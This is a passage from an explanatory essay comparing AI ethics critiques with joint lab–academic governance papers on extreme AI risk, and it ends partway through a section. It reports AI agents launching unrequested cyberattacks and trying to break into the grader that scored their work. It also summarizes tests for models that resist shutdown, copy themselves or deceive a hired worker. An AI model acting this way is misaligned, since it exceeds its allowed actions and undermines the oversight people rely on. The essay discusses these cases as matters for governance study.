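# AI ethics critiques of extreme-risk framing in joint lab–academic governance papers

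## The two research communities and the joint papers

Staff of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, write joint lab–academic governance papers with researchers at universities or non-profit institutes. Since 2020 these teams have proposed ways to test, audit and regulate advanced AI. Many of their papers focus on extreme risk, the possibility of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or damage in the billions of dollars. Other researchers, who study the harm AI systems already cause, object to this focus. They argue that it prioritizes speculative catastrophe and unenforceable company promises and draws attention away from current victims.

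Critics have often aimed this objection at open letters, government summits and statements by company heads rather than at joint papers, so anyone judging it has to find out what the critic was responding to.

### Two fields with one subject

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson believed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing until 2022, when he took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI and learned that the two communities despised each other. He compared them to the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström (2024), who retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks the joke is exaggerated but has more truth in it than one might wish. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, and he sees the difference between the fields as largely one of emphasis, since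 both ask what AI does to society and how to make that go well.

AI ethics research covers the harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and who is accountable for them. Broadly defined, it includes research on fairness and accountability. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field to work on biased algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how society and technology shape each other. The field has its own conferences, chiefly the Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, which first met in 2018. Its researchers typically treat a harm as something that has already happened to somebody, such as a wrongful arrest, a refused loan or a badly paid job labelling violent images. How serious they consider a harm depends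 partly on who bears it, and they give priority to affected communities, the people who live with a system's effects without having chosen, built or bought it.

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control, often focusing on future systems more capable than today's. Its oldest problem, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, is how to get a powerful machine to pursue the goal its builders intended rather than one they specified badly. Bristow and colleagues point out that many people now in the field joined it because of existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They publish at the major machine-learning conferences, but much of their work appears first, or only, without peer review, as preprints or on lab websites and discussion forums. They consider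 harms that have not happened yet, including harms to future generations, and weigh them by size and likelihood.

The difference in emphasis rests on a disagreement about facts, which Bristow and colleagues put near the root of the quarrel. Safety researchers mostly think that someone will eventually be able to build an AI agent that nobody can control, while ethics researchers mostly think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Money spent on runaway AI looks wasted to people who hold the second view, and neglecting the problem looks reckless to people who hold the first.

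These descriptions are generalizations, and Bristow and colleagues spend much of their essay criticizing them. The two camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. Their names are misleading, because reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a man arrested over a false face match was never unsafe, and concern for future generations is as much an ethical position as concern about bias. Häggström would also drop the older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", because by 2024 many leading experts thought the decisive advances in AI might come within the decade.

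### A present harm: error rates in face analysis

Present harms are injuries and injustices that people have already traced to AI systems in use, or to the way companies build them. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a famous early measurement of one such harm, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Microsoft sold one of the three.

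Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two standard collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in them had lighter skin, so a product could fail badly on dark faces and still score well. They therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for skin tone and for the share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. In the spring of 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, and broke down the errors by sex and skin type.

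| Error rate (%) | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company might quote the average in the first column to show that its product is ready for the market. The second column shows who bears most of the errors behind that average. Poor photographs could have explained some of the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where picture quality was high and skin tone varied most. The pattern held there, and every mistake that Microsoft's product made was on a darker-skinned woman.

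Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had quickly released new versions, which cut the error for darker women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap between its best-served and worst-served groups, and IBM had halved its gap. Amazon, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.4% of darker women and no lighter men. In June 2020, after mass protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would not sell the technology to the police for the time being.

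Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, though, and identification is the one that puts people in jail. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (a US civil-rights group), count fourteen people whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false face match. One is Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in custody over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Somebody on an email list for police and private investigators had run the suspect's picture through face recognition software and sent back her name, and no detective checked whether she could have been in Maryland.

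Most of the fourteen are Black, though Williams is white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most face recognition algorithms have shown bias in US government tests, but that the top-ranked ones now differ very little between groups. A more accurate program would not have made those detectives check an alibi, so the field asks who is responsible for a system as well as how often it errs.

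### An extreme risk: the hijacked internet

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a scenario involving the other kind of harm. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs. His scenario starts from a real incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the "grader" scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal.

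Amodei then argues that if the agents behaved just as badly but had the abilities he expects in six to twelve months, the swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is an extreme risk by the usual standard, but not an existential one, because humanity would recover.

Häggström sets out the stronger premises that the existential version needs. It must be possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. Someone must be able to build one fairly soon. And the machine must end up with goals that differ from ours, which he thinks may well happen unless its makers take great care to prevent it.

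Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, who counted mistakes, Amodei reasons from a small event to a large one that has not occurred. The earliest date in his forecast is March 2027, and no count of past cases can settle whether he is right. Much of the argument between the two communities is about how far policy should rely on this kind of reasoning.

### Joint papers, and what people confuse them with

Three well-known joint papers are *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind worked on each with academics or researchers at non-profit institutes. The papers' proposals range from outside audits to licences for the most powerful models.

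Companies and academics both gain from writing these papers together. The companies have unreleased models, the computing power to test them, and practical knowledge of training and testing, all of which outsiders lack. Academics bring expertise in law, economics and political science. They also bring credibility, because a plan for regulating AI that comes from an AI company alone looks like lobbying. In return, the academics get access to information and a better chance that some company will adopt what they propose. The two sides also often know each other already, which makes collaboration easier. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper from OpenAI, had come there from an institute at Oxford University. Critics distrust this exchange because a proposal that suits a company may be published under a university's name.

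An open letter is much slighter. Somebody drafts a page or less, collects signatures and publishes it to get attention. For example, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter contains an urgent request and some famous signatures, but no method or evidence to check.

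The series of government AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risk. Companies attend the summits and may announce promises there, but states issue the declarations.

Those promises are voluntary pledges by companies to take steps that the law does not require, with no legal penalty for failing to take them. Seven American companies made a set of these pledges at the White House in July 2023.

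The four are easy to confuse because the same people and ideas appear in all of them. A test recommended in a joint paper in May can become a company pledge by July and a summit agenda item by November. Still, a fair criticism of one may be unfair to another. Lack of space can explain why a one-sentence statement leaves out wrongful arrests, but not why a fifty-page paper does.

### From Google in 2020 to the slowdown calls of 2026

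By 2020 Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. She, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy these models consume and the prejudices in text that companies scrape from the web in quantities too large for anyone to inspect. The title refers to their argument that such a model strings words together by probability without understanding them, and that readers supply the meaning.

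In late November 2020, a Google executive ordered Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google's employees off it, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). She set conditions for complying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. A week later, she was taking part in workshops at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and told MIT Technology Review (2020) that the support there was "therapeutic". This is one disputed case, but it bears on joint papers because they depend on company staff being free to write critically about their employers' products, as Gebru, a prominent employee, had tried to do.

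The dispute reached the general public in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bristow and colleagues count more than 30,000 signatories. Ethics researchers immediately objected that the letter ignored harms the industry was already causing. In May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but made no specific demands of the labs. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed the March letter, all signed this statement.

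In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The accusation was reported around the world, including in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. According to Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, the little political debate there had been about AI rules had focused on data centres, jobs, mental health, algorithmic discrimination and civil liberties, but that week warnings of human extinction led the news for days. On 11 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told *Fortune* that he favoured a coordinated slowdown across the industry.

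Amodei's essay followed the next day. He had seen little sense in the 2023 pause because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them; it would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he wrote, the labs must improve their models more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees immediately. He also asked for common limits among labs in democratic countries and then an understanding with authoritarian governments, neither of which a company can achieve alone. Altman agreed and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right".

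The essay drew suspicion just as quickly. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Gebru had recently won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms. In a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Altman and Amodei were selling faulty systems as superintelligent ones and lobbying to police themselves. She called this regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. The charge fits the promise about evaluators, which was voluntary. It fits less well with the national law that Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, had requested on the day of the essay,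 which would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

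## What the joint papers say about harms and remedies

Gebru had Musk, Altman and Amodei in mind when she spoke of regulatory capture in 2026, and the loudest objections of 2023 were responses to an open letter. Whether such objections also apply to the joint papers depends on what those papers contain. Three of them are a good test because together they include the main proposals that lab staff and academics have made jointly.

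*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines ways to let outsiders check what AI companies claim about their own systems. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing AI models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the case for legislation and covers what a government would need to control the most powerful models. Readers can check these papers against two of the critics' claims, that they rank speculative catastrophe above present harms and that they leave the remedy to the companies.

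### Who wrote them

The paper by Brundage and colleagues has 59 authors, of whom ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google. Most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and non-profits. Lab staff made up a much larger share of the evaluation paper's authors. They were 13 of the 21, with ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues has 24 authors, and only eight listed an AI company, but its note on contributions shows that three of the six people who did most to write and steer it worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

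Headcounts like these overstate the separation between labs and academia, because some contributors moved from one to the other or had ties to both. Jade Leung, who co-wrote all three papers, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the first and at OpenAI for the other two. Allan Dafoe moved from the same institute to Google DeepMind. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield listed both the University of Toronto and OpenAI as affiliations at the same time.

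The two larger teams also warn that an author need not agree with everything in their paper. A sentence about licensing therefore does not commit OpenAI or every professor listed as an author, and critics who quote such a sentence as company policy go too far.

### What counts as the risk

Brundage and colleagues write about trust in AI developers and do not define extreme risk. By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and critics were complaining of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues note that air passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions for their safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. They argue that AI companies should likewise make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count against them. They focus on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Mass violence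 comes up mainly in an appendix on arms control and autonomous weapons.

The evaluation paper has the most explicit threshold. Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be extremely large even for a widely used system. Their examples are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. They also include severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, or "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse".

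Fourteen wrongful arrests would fall far short of those figures. A threshold on total damage excludes most of what AI ethics researchers study, regardless of how important the authors think it is, because those harms affect people one at a time. The example of public discourse is an exception. Many people would say that social media algorithms have already eroded it, so even this definition is not entirely about the future.

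To find out whether a model poses extreme risks, Shevlane and colleagues would test whether it has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons and copying itself to other machines. Harmful tendencies include pursuing goals that nobody gave it and resisting shutdown. As a cautious rule of thumb, they suggest that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if it would be capable of causing extreme harm if somebody misused it or it pursued the wrong goals.

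Anderljung and colleagues define a "frontier" model (a word some critics reject) as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Companies train foundation models on broad data, and users can adapt them to many tasks. The paper describes the harm as significant physical injury or the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale, but gives no figure for deaths or damage. Its examples are close to those in the evaluation paper: helping an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, mass-producing personalized disinformation, launching catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

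The word "could" matters in this definition because the team believed in July 2023 that no model then in use had such abilities, but wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next one did. They therefore needed a threshold that a company could check before training began. One option they discuss is the amount of computation, for example 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which would then have cost around $100 million or more. Lawmakers have since used similar thresholds.

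Their case for special rules rests on three difficulties. New abilities can appear in a model without warning, and its makers may discover them only after release. Safeguards on a released model are unreliable because users keep getting around them. Models also spread. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people had posted it on several websites within a week. Rules for particular settings, such as hospitals or police forces, would therefore miss a criminal who gets hold of a general-purpose model and belongs to no regulated profession. This is a decent argument for adding special rules, but it gives no reason to think that rules for particular settings matter less.

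### Bias, labour, privacy and the people affected

Brundage and colleagues begin the argument of their 2020 paper with present harms: bias, loss of privacy, digital addiction, the social harms of face recognition and of software that scores criminal defendants, disinformation, and damage to the quality and supply of jobs. They cite a racially biased health-care algorithm that affected millions of patients, and complaints that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. They suggest that auditors could examine where a system's data and labour come from. A separate technical section covers privacy. They also observe that marginalized communities often suffer most from AI and often lack the political power to resist it, so proving a company's claim false may change nothing.

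In the evaluation paper, Shevlane and colleagues note that developers already test for gender and racial bias, toxic output and much else, and they propose "extending this toolbox" to larger dangers. They cite fairness research as an example to follow, because early findings of bias in AI systems started new fields of study. The paper discusses workers as people whom testing might hurt. During tests of GPT-4, an outside evaluator had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues want safety protocols to prevent distress to such workers. None of their recommendations concerns privacy or employment.

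Anderljung and colleagues say that society should address the risks of current systems "urgently", and that their scheme would complement those efforts. They praise the AI ethics tradition of disclosing a model's risky features and ask for more of it. They also acknowledge that existing models pose risks, citing two works, one of which is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper from which Google had wanted its employees' names removed. But they offer no plan for addressing those risks. Their paper has no section on bias or working conditions, and it treats privacy mostly as something that auditors should respect.

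Each team gives a reason for its limits, but some reasons are better than others. Brundage and colleagues say they narrowed their subject from trust in general to verifiable claims to "stay in our lane", largely in response to outside reviewers' comments. They also admit that the workshop behind the paper had too few women, people of colour, disabled people and people from poor communities. The admission is candid, but it also means that the paper was limited by who attended the workshop.

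Shevlane and colleagues exclude two kinds of risk, though they call both important. They leave out structural risks, which arise from how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because testing a model on its own reveals little about them. They also leave out harm from models that do an important job badly, because ordinary accuracy tests should catch it.

A false face match belongs in that last category, but its history weakens the reason for putting it there. Ordinary accuracy tests missed the failures in face analysis until Buolamwini and Gebru built a better test. A paper about methods can fairly stick to one method, but this one overstates how well existing methods would handle everything else.

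The regulation paper assumes that other laws will deal with AI in policing, hiring or medicine, while frontier rules cover the dangers that those laws miss. This works only if legislatures pass the other laws. Two of the examples that Anderljung and colleagues cite, the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 and a Canadian bill, never came into force. They could not have known this in July 2023, but describing frontier rules as a "complement" to other laws promises less when few of those laws exist.

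### What companies should do, and what the law should make them do

The 2020 paper ends in ten recommendations:

1. A coalition of interested parties should set up a task force on how to carry out and pay for audits by third parties.
2. Organisations that develop AI should run red-team exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and should share their methods.
3. Developers should try out bias and safety bounties.
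4. Developers should share more information about incidents in which an AI system caused harm or might have.
5. Standards bodies should work with academia and industry on audit trails, or logs of how a system came about and what it did, for uses where safety is critical.
6. Developers and funders should support research into interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output.
7. Developers should build and share tools that protect personal data during machine learning.
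8. Industry and academia should design security features for AI chips.
9. At least one lab should measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail.
10. Governments should pay for far more computing power for academics, so that they can check what companies claim.

Five of these remedies are directed only at developers. Only the last mentions governments, and it is a request for government funding. None would impose a legal duty on anyone.

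The third recommendation from Brundage and colleagues was that AI companies pay people who find bias in their systems, just as software companies often pay strangers a "bug bounty" for reporting a security flaw. Of the recommendations, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a simple account of lab-academic papers. At the time, outsiders had little incentive to look for bias and no formal way to report it, and journalists and civil-society groups did most of the work of finding it.

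A bounty would pay for that work and could cover any kind of AI system, including one that only sorts loan applications. But the company would still decide what counts as bias, what a finding is worth and when to fix it. The team suggests that users might go to the company instead of "the court of public opinion", though it accepts in a footnote that going public is sometimes right. Companies improved their face-analysis products after Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates and named the companies. They would have had less to fear from ignoring the finding if it had gone into a private reporting scheme.

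Brundage and colleagues discuss stronger forms of auditing than they recommend. They describe four forms, ranging from a company's internal check with partial disclosure to an independent body with government-backed power to police and punish. Auditors could examine search engines for harmful bias or check how well a company protects privacy. Another possibility is a "regulatory market", in which the government sets the goals and private inspectors compete to enforce them. They recommend only a task force to study the options, and they leave open who would pay. But they also write that private audits should add to government regulation rather than replace it, and that regulation "will be required" to make developers back up their important claims with evidence. The charge of relying on voluntary measures is therefore accurate for their recommendations but leaves out their support for regulation.

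Shevlane and colleagues make four recommendations to developers and four to policymakers. They say developers should research evaluations for extreme risk, write internal policies for responding to the results, give outside researchers access to models, and educate policymakers. Governments could track dangerous capabilities through a formal reporting process, invest in independent evaluators, require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems and of their developers' risk assessments, and write the evaluations into regulation to prohibit deploying models that pose an extreme risk.

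"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists what developers "should" do, but only what policymakers "could" do. Until a government acts on those suggestions, the company runs the tests, interprets them and decides whether to continue. The paper does say that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause training, and that a mature system might require an auditor's or regulator's approval before a risky training run. It also warns that a developer might train a model to pass the tests, as Volkswagen built cars to pass emissions tests, and so recommends that auditors keep some tests secret. A critic will still notice that the fourth recommendation to developers has companies teaching the people who may regulate them.

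The regulation paper is much harder on voluntary measures. "Self-regulation is unlikely to provide sufficient protection", Anderljung and colleagues write, and they suspect that this was already true of the leading models of 2023. They see three building blocks for a law:

- a process for setting safety standards, in which AI ethics experts and consumer representatives would sit alongside safety experts, AI researchers and academics;
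- information for regulators, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- a way to make companies comply.

The standards would start with four duties. A developer would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably people can control it. Outside experts would then examine the model, with enough time and access to do so properly. The results would determine whether and how the developer may release it. A low-risk model would need no extra restrictions, but if a model posed severe risks that the developer could not reduce, the developer would have to withhold it, guard it against theft and consider deleting it. After release, the developer would watch for new information and repeat the assessment, perhaps every three months.

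The team expects further standards for the most advanced models over time. Under these standards, developers would avoid large jumps in ability from one model to the next, use the best available alignment techniques, predict a model's abilities before training it, set up internal checks on risk, and improve security.

The enforcement proposals in the joint papers draw on financial regulation. A supervisory authority could publicly name companies that break the rules, fine them, or bar them from the market. Licensing would go further. A company would need permission to release a frontier model, as a drug company does to sell a drug, and might also need permission to train it. A licence that covered only release could come too late, because thieves can steal a model before release and developers often use new models internally first. The United States already applies development-stage controls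 to experimental aircraft and to laboratories that hold dangerous germs.

The paper supports licensing only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and says that imposing it on the AI systems of 2023 might have been an excessive burden. Governments would first need workable standards, reliable tests and expert staff. The paper is firm that governments must enforce safety rules but tentative about when and how. A suspicious reader could see a delay that suits AI companies, especially as a third of the authors listed one as an affiliation. Against that reading, companies rarely propose that they should need a government's permission to build their main product.

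The critics were right to worry about regulatory capture, but Anderljung and colleagues had not overlooked it. They warn that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to favour it, and that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences. To guard against this, they suggest using independent experts, rotating regulators between posts, requiring a waiting period before regulators take jobs in the industry, and consulting academia and civil society in detail before any of the proposals takes effect.

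### A similar argument without lab coauthors

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) helps test whether lab coauthors were the source of the emphasis on catastrophe. If they were, academics writing without them should have produced something milder. None of the paper's 25 authors listed a frontier lab as an affiliation, and most held university posts. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

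"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" describes more extreme dangers than any of the joint papers, ranging from social injustice, instability, inequality, surveillance and automated warfare to the possible extinction of humanity. It also names discrimination and misinformation as harms that are already evident, and says that dealing with present and future harms is "not a question of either/or" because the two often share causes and solutions. Its support for that last point is thin, consisting of a magazine essay by one of its own co-authors and a list of policy proposals from the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction.

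Bengio and colleagues want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. They do not say how much of this money should go to those aims and how much to controlling future systems.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends that regulators require incident reports, registration of frontier systems and access for auditors from the start of development. It places the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays within acceptable limits. Developers and owners would be legally responsible for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. The paper also says governments must be ready to license the most capable systems or halt their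 development. It supports voluntary commitments only until the rules are complete. These would be "if-then" commitments, which state what a company will do if its model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability.

The comparison has serious limits. Four of the 25 authors, including Bengio and Hadfield, had also co-written the 2020 paper. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023, Jeff Clune was advising Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan joined Google DeepMind after the team had written the manuscript. A short article in *Science* also lends itself to stronger language than a long policy paper. Even so, a paper can clearly emphasize catastrophe without a lab employee as a co-author. If company staff influenced anything, it was more likely the caution about remedies.

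| | Brundage and colleagues | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Bias, loss of privacy, addiction, face recognition, disinformation, worse or fewer jobs | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control; distress to workers during tests | Biological and chemical weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks, loss of control | Discrimination, inequality, surveillance, crime, warfare, loss of control, extinction |
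| Harms set aside | Questions of trust outside the authors' expertise | Structural risks; models that do a job badly | Harms from current systems and from narrow models, for other rules to cover | None by name, but the strictest scrutiny is for frontier systems |
| Measures left to companies | Red teams, bounties, incident sharing, privacy tools, a trial of computing measurement | Research, internal policies, access for outsiders, educating policymakers | Self-regulation and certification, as a first step | "If-then" commitments until laws are complete |
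| Measures required by law | Regulation in principle; none among the ten recommendations | Options: audits, formal reporting, a bar on deploying models that pose extreme risk | Government enforcement, with fines and licences as options | Audits, incident reports, registration, liability; powers to license and halt |
| Role for the public or people harmed | Anyone may report flaws for a reward | An audience for test results | Consumer representatives and public comment on standards | Research on including many populations' values; liability for harm |

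On the text alone, the two parts of the objection mostly apply to different papers. Brundage and colleagues take present harms seriously but recommend nothing binding, while Anderljung and colleagues cover present harms only briefly but want the state to enforce the rules. The evaluation paper comes closest to fitting both parts, although it lists mandatory audits as an option.

The bottom row of the table supports the critics more. A bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, whether or not the flaw hurt them. Consumer representatives may comment on standards but cannot block a product. None of the recommendations in the three joint papers would give an injured person a claim for compensation, and the liability that Bengio and colleagues propose is for the developers and owners of frontier AI. An audit or bounty of the kind proposed in 2020 might have covered the program that matched Kimberlee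 Williams's face to a suspect's, if its maker had agreed to one. The frontier rules that two of these teams later proposed would not have applied to the program, because it does one narrow job.

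## The critics' case

Few of the critics were responding to a joint paper. Some of their criticism of letters, summits and company heads also applies to the joint papers, but some of it is about particular people.

Critics also tend to make several arguments at once, so it is easy to mistake a rebuttal of one for a rebuttal of all. There are at least five, and they depend on different facts. For example, a reader can reject the claim about distraction and still think that AI companies have too much control over the remedy.

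### Catastrophe uses up the attention

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major had a personal reason to dislike the pause letter of March 2023. The letter cited their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Gebru complained that the letter's authors had misinterpreted the paper.

Within days the four replied through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after working at Google. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves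 in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such suggestions and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

The critics argue that politicians, journalists and funders have limited attention, and that the end of humanity makes a more gripping story than a refused loan, so people who are refused loans lose out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic writing on existential risk from AI, state the first premise explicitly, saying that whatever society devotes to one possible future is inevitably taken from some other problem.

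Computing also quotes a subtler complaint from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. He said the letter raised real subjects but covered only a futuristic version of each, leaving out the one already hurting people. The passage on work, at least, supports him. As reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the question is whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". A labour researcher would have started with the people whose jobs software has already made worse.

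The boldest version of this critique comes from AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning group that investigates automated decisions. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, the heads of several tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to damaging science by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies found a more effective tactic, one that even the nuclear industry never tried, which is to emphasize future dangers so heavily that present ones seem small.

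His evidence is a change in how officials described the risks of AI. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed these risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

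The timing is suggestive, but ChatGPT also came out between the two periods being compared, and it would have changed what politicians worried about even without the letter. The pause letter would also have been an odd way for the leading labs to serve their interests, since their heads had not signed it and it would have stopped their main work. Kayser-Bril does point out that none of the executives who signed it stopped training models afterward. He does not claim to have found a plot, and thinks it more likely that company heads noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

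Awkwardly for the critics, the claim that existential risk is a distraction can also suit AI companies. The philosophers Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) list Nick Clegg alongside Gebru among the sceptics who make this claim. Clegg was then in charge of global affairs at Meta, which had its own frontier models to protect from new rules.

The weak point is the premise that people have a fixed amount of attention. A voter who starts to worry about extinction may also come to care about face recognition. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this premise experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

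AlgorithmWatch reaches the same conclusion with an argument that depends less on headlines. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) criticize the use of multiplication in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy would certainly prevent 1,000 wrongful arrests and a rival policy would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If you count only the eight billion people alive today, the rival policy saves 8,000 lives on average. If you also count 10<sup>16</sup> people who might live in the future, it saves ten billion, which outweighs any present harm, however certain or unjust.

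Loi and colleagues object that the "one in a million" figure is an opinion. Researchers get such figures by polling experts about an event without precedent, then use them in calculations as if they were known odds. The method may also favour dangers that can be explained with a short, simple story. In a longer story, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave the world unable to deal with its next great threat. Loi and colleagues find this about as plausible a route to collapse as a rogue AI, though they concede that empirical research is needed to show how common the bias is. People who believe that basic rights must not be traded off also cannot express that belief as a number in the calculation.

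This criticism applies to a philosophy that some safety researchers hold and, at most, indirectly to the joint papers, which do not base their case on this calculation. Shevlane and colleagues set their threshold in deaths and dollars, and it does not depend on concern for the distant future.

### An agent did it

Twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, recently signed a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Safety researchers use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system has the wrong goals. Ringer (2026) points out in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that the signatories were complaining about companies instead. The companies use famous open problems to show off their models and rush out the results, which harms mathematicians.

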